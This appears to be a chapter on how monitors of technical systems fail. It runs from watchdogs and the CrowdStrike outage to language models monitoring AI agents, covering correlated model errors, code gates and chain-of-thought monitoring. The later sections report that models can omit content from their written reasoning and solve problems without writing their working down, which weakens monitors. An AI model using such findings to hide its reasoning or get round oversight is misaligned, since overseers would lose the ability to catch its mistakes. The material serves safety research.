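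Whether the monitor should act on such an alarm depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is genuine, *M* the cost of ignoring a genuine alarm and *F* the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile if *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If ignoring a genuine alarm costs £100,000 and acting on a false one causes a cold shower, counted as a £10 loss, the monitor should act whenever *p* exceeds 0.01%. At 1 in 300, or 0.33%, it should switch off the heater. If the same tank supplies a factory that loses £1,000 each time the heater trips, the threshold is about 1%, so the monitor should not act on this evidence alone.

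OmegaGen's watchdogs repeat a failed check before acting on it, which works well when the error was only temporary. If the tank's false readings were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce false alarms from 32 a year to about one in 30,000 years. Two in a row are much more likely if the same loose wire causes both. Waiting for another reading also delays the response, and the Therac-25 delivered massive overdoses while its software waited for a third high reading.

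The harm from a false intervention can rise steeply when a monitor acts on many components. If ten servers are each working at 85% of capacity and a monitor wrongly removes one, the other nine must work at 94%. If it removes a second, the remaining eight would have to work at 106%, so they fail, and the monitor then has apparently good reasons to remove them too.

Huang and colleagues report a case of this kind in Azure's storage service. One server was running out of capacity, but a bug in the reporting hid this from the manager that distributed the data. The manager kept sending data to the server, which crashed, restarted and crashed again. A failure detector eventually classified the server as beyond repair and took it out of service. That put more pressure on the other servers, which began to fail in the same way, and the failures spread catastrophically. The detector had correctly identified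 that the server kept crashing but not why, and removing the server made the shortage worse. A limit on how many servers the detector could remove in an hour would have slowed the spread and given people time to find the cause.

A monitor that stops responding can also do harm if other components have to wait for it. According to Lou and colleagues, Microsoft's Office 365 mail service was down for eight hours because an antivirus module got stuck on a suspicious message. The designer of such a module has to choose what happens to mail when the module hangs. Letting mail through unchecked gives attackers a reason to make the module hang, but holding the mail means that a fault in the module can disrupt the whole service. Livewire can suspend the virtual machine it monitors while the detector restarts, which is safe against intruders but interrupts whatever the machine was doing.

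### The CrowdStrike outage and the Windows kernel

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to Falcon, a security monitor made by CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. Falcon looks for signs of intrusion on the computers where it runs. Part of it is a driver inside the Windows kernel, where it has a full view of the system and is harder for an intruder to disable.

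The update contained new detection rules, not new program code. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, explains that one type of rule had 21 fields, but the driver supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the missing value had never mattered. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so the driver tried to read a 21st value past the end of the list, causing an invalid memory access. Because the driver ran in the kernel, the error crashed the whole computer instead of a single program.

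CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the update because the tool was also written for a driver that supplied 21 values. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers crashed again each time they started, so someone had to delete the file on each one by hand. CrowdStrike had sent the rules to all its customers at once. A gradual release would have limited the damage, but some customers would have waited longer for the new rules.

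A fault in Falcon crashed the healthy computers it was running on. In most of the earlier cases where a monitor shared parts with a system, a fault in the system disabled the monitor instead. Garfinkel and Rosenblum had pointed out in 2003 that a critical fault in a detector inside the kernel will often crash the entire system.

Microsoft and the security companies met in September 2024 to discuss how to prevent a repetition. The result was the Windows endpoint security platform, which became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, the platform lets security products run as ordinary programs outside the kernel and still be notified of, and block, activity involving files, running programs and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Windows also has mechanisms to recover if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble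 during startup.

The move out of the kernel has only begun. Eight companies have announced products that will use the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release theirs by the end of 2026, and the others, including CrowdStrike, plan to follow in the first half of 2027. Microsoft's own Defender will initially be available only as a preview. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that these products will move only partly out of the kernel. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its protection in the kernel, not replace it. A fault in the part that stays in the kernel could still crash the computer.

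Moving detectors out of the kernel also makes them easier for an intruder with administrator rights to attack, which was one reason designers had moved them into the kernel. The products depend on Windows for their view of the system, and the first release covers only certain kinds of activity. Several competing products will now get data from the same Microsoft component, so a flaw in it could deprive all of them of that data at once.

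## Who checks the monitor

CrowdStrike had a tool that checked new detection rules before release, but a mistake in the tool let the faulty update through. A second tool could have checked the first, and it might have been wrong too. The general problem is a regress:

1. Nobody can rely on a component unless a separate monitor checks it.
2. A monitor is a component.
3. Every monitor therefore needs a monitor of its own, which needs another, and so on.

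A real system has a limited number of components, so the chain of monitors must either stop at a component that nothing monitors or loop back, as when two monitors check each other.

The regress depends on the first premise, which is too strong. Engineers can have other grounds for relying on a component, such as a proof, a recent test or the knowledge that its likely breakdowns are harmless. Each extra level also matters less than the one before. Suppose the hot-water tank's controller fails once in ten years, and the cut-off is out of order on one in 1,000 of those occasions. The water then boils about once in 10,000 years, and a monitor for the cut-off would make a difference only then. The owner can reasonably stop there if the 1 in 1,000 figure is right, but keeping it right takes some effort because a cut-off can break without anyone noticing.

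German car makers set a similar limit in E-Gas, their shared guidelines for monitoring electronic throttles. According to *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's guide to them, a car must stay controllable after any single error, and after a single error combined with a latent one (a hidden fault, such as a broken cut-off). Other double faults need only be handled as the state of the art requires.

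### Verifying a small monitor

The chain can stop at a monitor so simple that engineers can check its whole design. Suppose the cut-off's logic depends on a temperature reading with 256 possible values, a reset button, and one stored bit that records whether it has tripped. Engineers can check all 256 × 2 × 2 = 1,024 combinations and confirm, for example, that the heater stays off after a trip until someone presses the button. Littlewood and Rushby's "possibly perfect" channel depends on this kind of simplicity.

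The method assumes that the rules are right and that the hardware follows them. Checking 1,024 combinations would not reveal that 90°C is too high a threshold for a powerful heater, or that the relay's contacts have welded shut. Someone also has to verify the check itself, but people can do that without a deadline of a few seconds, and one check of the design covers every copy of the device.

When a monitor is too complex to verify, a simpler one can check a few of its most important properties. In *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino describe a safety kernel for cooperating cars. The kernel monitors the car's complex software and makes the car fall back on simpler functions when, say, the video processing is late. The kernel must also meet a deadline, so they add a hardware observer connected to the computer's internal bus. When the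 kernel's first instruction appears on the bus, the observer starts a countdown. If the countdown reaches zero before the last instruction appears, the observer signals a violation. A second counter detects whether the kernel has received more messages than its timing allows for.

The observer needs no extra code in the kernel and does not slow it down. But a kernel that quickly reaches a wrong conclusion would pass both checks. The countdown also runs on the system clock, so if that clock stopped, the kernel and the countdown would both stop. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) gives a separate clock and power supply as examples of what makes a watchdog independent enough.

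### When the monitor falls silent

Designers can also make a system default to a safe state when its monitor fails. The tank's relay might have a spring that opens the heater circuit unless the monitor keeps supplying current. If the monitor loses power or its wire breaks, the heater turns off without a second monitor having to detect the failure.

A steady current is poor evidence that the monitor is working, though, because a short circuit in the monitor's output could supply it indefinitely. A better design requires a signal that keeps changing, such as ten pulses a second, and opens the relay when the pulses stop, whether the output is stuck on or off. This design still doesn't catch a monitor that keeps pulsing while it misjudges the temperature.

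This approach assumes that the system has a safe state, and every breakdown of the monitor interrupts the system's operation. For the tank, the result is a cold shower, but stopping a car can be dangerous, so the E-Gas guidelines permit an engine stop only when no other controllable reaction is available. They recommend graded responses, which might start by restarting one task and end by resetting the whole control unit.

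### Circuits that expose their own faults

In a self-checking circuit, ordinary use reveals faults in the circuit itself. The two-wire checker is a classic example. It works with bits that each travel on a pair of wires carrying opposite values, so 01 and 10 are valid, and 00 or 11 means that something has broken. The checker takes two pairs, (*a*, *a*′) and (*b*, *b*′), and combines them into one output pair (*f*, *g*):

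*f* = (*a* AND *b*′) OR (*a*′ AND *b*)

*g* = (*a* AND *b*) OR (*a*′ AND *b*′)

This truth table gives the output *fg* for all 16 inputs:

| | *bb*′ = 01 | *bb*′ = 10 | *bb*′ = 00 | *bb*′ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aa*′ = 01 | 01 | 10 | 00 | 11 |
| *aa*′ = 10 | 10 | 01 | 00 | 11 |
| *aa*′ = 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| *aa*′ = 11 | 11 | 11 | 00 | 11 |

The output is valid only when both input pairs are valid. An ordinary checker that signals "all is well" on a single wire could get stuck on that signal. Here both output wires have to keep changing as the valid inputs change, so a stuck wire soon produces an invalid output, 00 or 11.

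At least one valid input also exposes any single stuck gate inside the checker. The checker has four AND gates, and each of the four valid inputs turns on exactly one of them. If the gate for *a* AND *b* is stuck at 0, the input 10, 10 gives 00 instead of 01. If it is stuck at 1, *g* is always 1, and the input 01, 10 gives 11 instead of 10. Similar reasoning covers the other gates.

Suppose the tank's cut-off receives the temperature as a binary number in whole degrees, and a checker covers the two lowest bits. As the water warms from 60°C to 63°C, those bits go through all four combinations, which would expose a stuck gate within minutes. A checker on two overheating alarms would be much less useful, because both alarms normally stay at 0. It would receive the same input for years, and most of its gates would go untested unless the designer added test signals.

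The method assumes that faults occur one at a time, far enough apart for all four valid inputs to come up between them. It also misses a wrong value that is still valid, such as a pair that flips from 01 to 10. Some part also has to act on the final output, perhaps a relay circuit that keeps the heater on only while the two wires differ, and engineers need a reason other than this method to rely on that part.

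### Question-and-answer monitoring in cars

The E-Gas design has three levels:

- **Level 1** reads the accelerator pedal and controls the throttle.
- **Level 2** checks Level 1's inputs, outputs and operation, normally on the same processor.
- **Level 3** checks the processor itself, with the help of a separate monitoring chip that can trigger a response on its own.

Level 2 can catch a programming mistake in Level 1, but a damaged processor might run both levels wrongly. The chip therefore keeps giving the processor small calculations to do. Texas Instruments (2020) describes the procedure for one such chip, the TPS6593-Q1:

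1. The chip provides a four-bit question, so there are 16 possible questions.
2. The processor puts the question through a fixed series of arithmetic operations, which gives a 32-bit answer.
3. The processor sends the answer as four separate bytes, at set times.
4. The chip accepts the answer only if the bytes are correct.

On a related chip, according to Texas Instruments (2022), the first three bytes of the answer must arrive in order during one time window and the last byte during the next, so a correct answer sent at the wrong time fails.

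A leftover timer routine would have a harder time supplying a calculated answer than a simple watchdog's signal, especially if the designer spreads the calculation across the Level 2 checks. Suppose the pedal check multiplies the question by 3 and the throttle check then adds 5. The answer to question 6 is 23. If the throttle check never runs, the processor sends 18 and the chip rejects it. A support page from the chip's maker, *Is there example code to calculate the answer bytes*, advises against storing answers in a table, because calculating them tests more of the processor's logic.

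One wrong answer does not usually cause a reset. Texas Instruments (2012) describes another of its chips, which counts failures and can reset the processor at the next failure after the count reaches 7. Starting from zero, that takes eight failures in a row. Counting failures this way keeps brief disturbances from causing a reset, but a faulty processor may keep controlling the throttle before the reset.

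The processor can check the chip in return by deliberately sending a wrong answer and seeing whether the failure count goes up. Some chips also test themselves. The TPS65381A-Q1 from Texas Instruments checks its voltage monitors at power-up and whenever the processor requests it. None of these tests would reveal a mistake in Level 2's rule for a reasonable throttle opening, because the processor would carry out the wrong rule perfectly and answer every question correctly.

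The three-level design dates from the 1990s, and processors have changed since. In *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept*, Großmann, Hirz and Fabian (2016) ask whether safety-certified microcontrollers could replace it. These microcontrollers can compare the results of several cores, but cores on one chip may still share a clock and a power supply.

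### Proof tests

Many protective components sit idle for years, so ordinary use reveals little about whether they still work. A proof test is a periodic test for hidden faults. For example, the tank's owner might heat the water to 90°C once a year, under supervision, to check that the cut-off trips.

Suppose the cut-off breaks without any sign about once in 50 years, a rate of 0.02 a year. If the owner tests it every year and repairs it immediately, a fault stays hidden for six months on average. The probability that the cut-off is out of order at a random moment is then about

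rate × test interval ÷ 2 = 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1%

Monthly tests would lower this to less than 0.1%. If nobody tested the cut-off during a 20-year life, the average would be about 18%.

These figures assume that the test finds every fault. Suppose the owner only presses a test button, which opens the relay but does not test the probe, and that a fifth of all faults are in the probe. The probe faults build up undetected over the 20 years, and the average probability rises from 1% to about 4.7%. Pressing the button monthly instead of yearly lowers it only to about 4.0%. A test that included the probe would help far more than pressing the button more often.

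Testing can also leave a protective device disabled, as may have happened to the high-level switch at Buncefield. Automatic tests avoid some of these human mistakes and can run much more often. The E-Gas guidelines require a test of the redundant shut-off paths in every driving cycle, the period between starting and stopping the engine. A fault the test can find therefore stays hidden for little more than one trip.

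### Units that test one another

Mutual testing lets the chain of monitors loop back on itself. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966; journal version 1967) works out when this can locate the faulty parts of a system. In its model, each test of one unit by another gives 0 for a pass or 1 for a fail. A working unit always gives the correct result, but a faulty unit may give either result, whatever the condition of the unit it tests.

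Take three units in a ring, with at most one of them faulty. A tests B, B tests C and C tests A. There are eight possible sets of results:

| A tests B | B tests C | C tests A | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No fault |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | A is faulty |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A is faulty |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | B is faulty |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | B is faulty |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | C is faulty |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | C is faulty |
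| 1 | 1 | 1 | Impossible with at most one fault |

Each faulty unit has two rows because the test it runs can give either result. No row matches more than one unit, so the results always identify the faulty one.

Any unit that passes its test must be working. If its tester works, the pass is correct. If its tester is faulty, the tester is the only faulty unit, so the unit it passed works. In the row 1, 0, 1, B passes C, so C works. C's result for A is therefore correct, and A is faulty.

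Two units that test each other cannot reliably identify which one is faulty. If A and B each report that the other is faulty, either report could be the false one. Repeating the tests does not help, because a faulty unit can keep giving the same false result.

The same symmetry can prevent larger groups from locating their faults. Suppose *t* of 2*t* units are faulty. Each half might pass all its own units and fail all those in the other half, so the test results would not show which half is faulty. Locating up to *t* faults therefore takes at least 2*t* + 1 units, and Preparata and colleagues prove that this number is enough with a suitable arrangement of tests. At least *t* other units must also test each unit, since a smaller number of testers might all be faulty.

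Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that these two conditions are sufficient as long as no two units test each other. Suppose instead that A and B test each other, and A also tests C. Each of the three units has one tester, but if A and B fail each other and A passes C, either A or B could be the faulty one.

Locating every fault in one round can take many tests. Locating two faults among five units takes ten, because each unit needs two testers. A ring of five units needs only five tests, but it cannot always locate both faults. If units 1 and 2 are both faulty, the results may be the same as if only unit 1 were. However, the ring always identifies at least one faulty unit, so engineers can replace it and test again.

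A car's processor and its monitoring chip are only two units, so a disagreement between them does not show which one is broken. This is acceptable if the car can safely close the throttle whenever they disagree. A system that must keep running needs a third unit, or some independent reason to suspect one of the two.

The model's weakest assumption is the limit on the number of faults. If A and B are both faulty, the results can be 0, 1, 1, and the table then identifies C as faulty, even though it is the only unit that works. A design mistake common to all three units could easily push the number of faults past the limit. Real tests also miss some faults, even when the tester works. Something outside the ring still has to read the results, though a table with eight rows is easy to verify.

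### A tower of AI supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita applies the regress to general-purpose AI. Suppose a second AI supervises the first, a third supervises the second, and so on. The paper argues that no such tower, however tall, can guarantee in advance that the first AI will stay safe:

1. To check everything that a general AI might do, a supervisor must itself be general.
2. The supervisor, like the AI it supervises, modifies itself.
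3. It follows from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program's next modification will preserve a given property.
4. Nobody can therefore certify in advance that the top supervisor will keep working correctly, and every guarantee lower down depends on it.

A weaker supervisor would not help, according to the paper, because it would examine the AI's behaviour on only a limited set of inputs. The AI could change its response to a single input outside that set without changing the supervisor's verdict. The paper applies this dilemma to scalable oversight, a family of proposals for having weaker or comparable systems oversee stronger ones.

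The conclusion about the top supervisor does not follow from Rice's theorem. The theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular program, and the supervisor at the top of a tower is one particular program, chosen by the engineers. Finding such a proof for a large AI system may be far beyond anyone's ability in practice, but the theorem does not show that it is impossible. The paper does acknowledge that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question.

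The paper also assumes without argument that a general supervisor modifies itself. A fixed program can be general too. The interpreter for a programming language, for instance, can run any program in that language without changing its own code. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that lasting certification is possible for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, so engineers could freeze the supervisor, but it then could not adapt as the AI changes. They would also have to check each new version of the AI before it runs, or it would act without a certificate during the check. Waiting for the check interrupts the AI's work.

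A supervisor needs to be general only if it has to check everything. The tank's cut-off, for example, enforces one limit and contains no model of the controller. The argument against weak supervisors also does not apply to a monitor that checks every command, because such a monitor does not judge the AI from a fixed sample of inputs. If the AI responds to an unusual input with a dangerous command, the monitor receives that command when the AI issues it. The monitor still has to recognise the danger, which is easy for a rule such as "never transfer more than £10,000" and much harder for "never give misleading advice".

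Gumbau Mezquita is right that restrictions have drawbacks. Requiring the AI to prove that each action is safe also blocks safe actions whose proofs are too long to check. Limiting the AI to plans of a few steps makes checking easier, but then the AI can't consider long-term consequences. A narrow rule doesn't prevent most possible harm. An AI could obey the £10,000 limit and still send £450,000 to a thief in 50 transfers of £9,000. A limit on the daily total would prevent that, but the monitor would then have to keep a record of past transfers, and every rule of this kind makes the monitor harder to verify.

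## AI models as monitors of AI agents

A rule such as "never give misleading advice" is too vague for a simple program to check, so developers often give the job to another AI model. Language models now commonly review an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). Such a monitor can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for. But the monitor is then the same kind of program as the agent, and sometimes both are the same model.

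### Four places for a monitor

An agent consists of a language model and software that runs the model in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent because it lets the agent work in several steps and change strategy along the way.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay suppliers. It has ordered chairs for £4,800 and paid a deposit of £1,200, so it still owes £3,600. The supplier's final invoice gives the full price in large type and mentions the deposit in a note. The payment goes like this:

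1. The software sends the model a text containing its instructions, a list of tools and the task of paying the invoice.
2. The model replies with a request to use a tool, in this case one that opens the invoice.
3. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model.
4. The model overlooks the deposit and requests a payment of £4,800 for order 92.
5. The software sends the payment to the bank.

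The model only produces text, and ordinary code turns that text into a payment. A monitor can therefore check the request before step 5. The model can include a verdict in the same reply as the request. The software can call the same model again in a new conversation to get a verdict, or call a different model, perhaps from another developer. A gate written in ordinary code can also compare the request with fixed rules.

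The table applies the six kinds of sharing from the hot-water tank to each arrangement.

| What agent and monitor share | Same call | Second call to the same model | Different model | Code gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program and memory | The model and all the text so far | The model, but not the conversation | Only the software that calls both | Nothing, if the gate is a separate program |
| Hardware and power | Everything | Usually one provider's computers | Possibly one cloud provider | Possibly the server that runs the agent's software |
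| Access rights | One set of instructions | Often one account | Often one administrator | The rules, if the agent can edit them |
| Sensors | The invoice and the agent's reading of it | Usually the invoice | Usually the invoice | Little, if the gate reads the company's ledger |
| Design origin | Everything | Everything about the model | Similar training data and methods | Little, unless the same misunderstanding shaped both |
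| Path to the payment | The model's own reply | The software that must act on the verdict | The software that must act on the verdict | Nothing, if only the gate can reach the bank |

A second model bought as a monitor differs from the first mainly in who designed it if both read the same invoice and the same administrator can switch off either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, similarly warns that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power.

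The last row depends on the software around the models. A model-based monitor can block a payment only if ordinary code holds every payment until the monitor approves it.

### When a model reviews its own work

Asking a model for a verdict in a second call costs little more than asking for it in the same call, and the verdict can be considerably more reliable. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on tasks that included repairing software and using a computer. In the repair task, a model wrote a patch and rated its correctness from 0 to 10. It gave the rating in the same reply, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a fresh conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message. The software's tests showed which patches worked.

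The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.99 for ratings made in a fresh conversation, 0.92 for those made in a later turn and 0.89 for those made in the same reply.

The bias was strongest for broken patches, which are the ones a monitor has to catch. In one of the other settings, it made a monitor five times as likely to approve unsafe code. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself. The position of the patch in the conversation had a larger effect, especially when the model had just produced the patch itself. Letting the model reason more before rating the patch did not consistently help.

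Developers can easily miss this problem because they often test monitors on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. Khullar and colleagues found much less bias on such examples, so a monitor that passes its tests can still do worse in use.

The score of 0.99 also supports using the second call. The agent and monitor were the same model, yet the monitor recognised nearly all of the agent's bad patches. Checking a patch may be easier than writing one, much as checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it. Checking the payment has less of this advantage, because a model that overlooks the deposit when it first reads the invoice could easily overlook it again.

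### Different models, same mistakes

A monitor from another developer helps only if it does not repeat the agent's mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from more than 350 models. One dataset covers 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

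Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. A company that replaces both its agent and its monitor with more accurate models may therefore get fewer mistakes in total, but the two models may share a larger proportion of them.

Comparison with random choice overstates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even two strangers would agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time. But a monitor also needs to catch tempting mistakes, such as the full price in large type.

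Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge others, treating the judge's own answers as correct. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company. This can happen even if the judge has no preference for familiar writing, because if the agent and the judge both arrive at the same wrong answer, such as £4,800, the judge marks it as correct.

Two narrower studies found even stronger agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the models'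 training data barely changed the result.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Developers sometimes use a panel of models and take the majority verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the extra models add. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main test had 1,000 sentence pairs, and the correct answer for each was the majority view of 100 people.

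If *k* judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and the measured φ of 0.391, this gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.18. However many judges with this correlation join the panel, the result stays below 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best single member on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or about 9%. In a second test, the panel did worse than its best member, with 77.7% against 84.2%. The pattern was the same in the legal study, where a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%, although on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

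In Eckhardt and Lee's model, separately developed programs fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Kohli tested a version of this explanation by grouping the sentence pairs according to how much people disagreed about them. In the main test, difficulty measured this way accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The pairs that were hard for the models often seem to have been different from the ones people disagreed about.

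These results concern majority votes, and a monitor can have a veto instead. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of wrong payments, and either can block a payment. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1%. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, both miss

0.1² + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 4.5%

That is more than four times the figure for independent monitors, but less than half of what one monitor misses alone. The second monitor is still useful, though it adds its own false alarms. The correlation used in this calculation comes from a language test, so the figure for payments could be quite different.

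Giving monitors different evidence may help more than adding models. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that monitors that approve payments tend to fail together when they read the same record, so independent sources matter more than the number of votes. A second model that reads only the invoice might well overlook a deposit, whereas even a weak model could find it in the ledger, where it has its own line.

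### Inconsistent models and incomplete rules

Besides making the same mistakes as other models, a model may give different answers to the same question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, made some tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

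The newer models completed more tasks and broke fewer rules, but overall reliability improved only a little. Agents often failed at a task they had completed on another attempt, and many were still sensitive to harmless rewording. On one of the two sets of tasks, the newer models were no better than the older ones at recognising which of their own attempts had failed.

A monitor built from such a model is likely to have the same limits. It might approve a payment on Monday and block an identical one on Tuesday, or change its verdict because someone rephrased its instructions. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model in their own study to judge whether agents broke the rules, and they acknowledge that this judge raises reliability concerns of its own.

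A code gate always returns the same result for the same facts, but it covers only the cases that someone anticipated. It can compare £4,800 with the balance of an order, but the ledger doesn't show whether the chairs arrived broken, in which case the company might want to withhold the money. A model that reads the company's emails could detect a complaint about the chairs, but it might miss it.

### Putting the rules in code

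Many developers write their rules into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found that this often fails. They tested agents for customer service, in-car assistance and medical records. When the rules were only in the instructions, 20% to 78% of tasks had violations that code could have prevented. Better models still break rules, but less often. On the customer-service tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%.

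For the payment agent, a code gate might enforce three rules:

- The supplier must be on the company's approved list.
- Total payments for an order must not exceed the order's value.
- A person must approve any payment above £10,000.

The second rule catches the mistake with the chairs, because £1,200 plus £4,800 is £6,000 and the order was worth £4,800. The gate rejects the request and returns a message that order 92 has £3,600 left to pay. The agent can then request the right amount.

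If only the gate holds the bank credentials, every payment has to pass through it, as the reference monitor concept requires. The agent can then only propose payments, just as the neural network in a Simplex system can only propose commands. The gate also becomes part of the trusted computing base. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) similarly notes that existing designs of this kind limit what an agent can do, regardless of what its model tends to do, but still depend on one trusted component that the agent's operator runs.

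Hong and colleagues examined every security and safety requirement in the three sets of tasks. Code could enforce 74% of them, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the values in a tool request. So about 70% of all the requirements needed checks no more complex than the payment rules above.

Other designs track where information comes from. Hong and colleagues describe CaMeL, which separates the steps an agent takes from the data it handles. For example, text in an invoice can supply an amount but cannot add a step to the plan. FIDES and PCAS track the flow of information through an agent's work, and Progent has a special language for stating which tools an agent may use and how.

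Hong and colleagues found that agents completed at least as many tasks with the rules in code as before, despite the common objection that gates make agents less useful by blocking legitimate work. One explanation they offer is that a refusal gives the agent clear feedback and a chance to try again, as with the £3,600, where the agent would have finished with the wrong result without the gate.

The finding may not carry over to every company. In tests like these, the right result normally obeys the rules, so a gate would rarely block it. Real rules can be out of date, and a payment limit set before a price rise would block correct payments. The 74% also comes from agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools. In addition, engineers can write a gate only for a rule that has been clearly stated. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of tests for agent security and safety, and 85% contained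 no requirement precise enough to verify. Many had no requirements at all, and others included instructions such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word.

Some restrictions work even when nobody can list the bad actions. *Guardrails Between Agents* discusses Meta's Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent working without supervision may have at most two of three abilities in one session: to read untrusted material, to access private data, and to change something outside the conversation. The payment agent reads suppliers' documents, uses the company's accounts and spends the company's money. It has all three abilities, so it would need supervision.

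The gate also depends on the details in the agent's request. If the agent gives order 29 instead of order 92, and order 29 has £20,000 left to pay, the gate checks the wrong line of the ledger and approves £4,800. Looking up the order from the supplier's number would catch this mistake, unless both orders went to the same supplier.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This can reveal a mistake that the request alone does not. For example, a payment of £4,800 for an order worth £4,800 looks normal, but if the reasoning mentions the deposit and still settles on the full price, a monitor can catch the mistake without access to the ledger. The monitor gets some of the inside view that made self-checks effective in the anti-missile programs, and it can still run on another company's computers.

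*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several organisations including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls monitoring an agent's reasoning promising and recommends using it alongside other methods. It also warns that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. An OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that a weak monitor was better at overseeing a stronger agent when it had access to the agent's reasoning, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

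The method's weakness is that the agent produces the evidence. The monitor is like a tank's cut-off that relies on the controller's own report of the temperature. This matters even when nobody intends harm, because a model can overlook the deposit without mentioning it in its reasoning, which leaves nothing there for the monitor to find.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's mistakes and misbehaviour are weakening. Some are weakening faster than Taylor and colleagues, who wrote the technical report, had expected.

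One of these properties is that models need to write their reasoning down to solve hard problems. AISI tested this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not how long the models took. Working out what a company still owes on some chairs takes a person much less than 40 minutes, though results from mathematics may not carry over to bookkeeping.

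Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to. The result is still a change from earlier in 2026, when OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote, even when told about the monitoring.

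OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text, the skill taught in initial training, can do more without written reasoning. Later training by reward, and training on text from other models, can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. However, it calls its two measures imperfect, and *Monitoring Monitorability* had found that training by reward did not materially reduce monitorability in the models of its time. That earlier study also found a partial remedy, which is to use a smaller model that reasons at greater length. Such a model performs as well as the larger one and is easier to monitor, but costs more to run.

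Suppose 10 of every 1,000 payment requests from an AI agent are wrong, and the agent's written reasoning reveals 6 of them. If a request's reasoning looks clean, the chance that it is wrong falls from 1% to about 0.4%. If a new model's reasoning reveals only 1 of the 10, clean reasoning lowers the chance only to about 0.9%. An alarm is as informative as before, because it still points to a visible mistake, but the absence of an alarm is now nearly uninformative.

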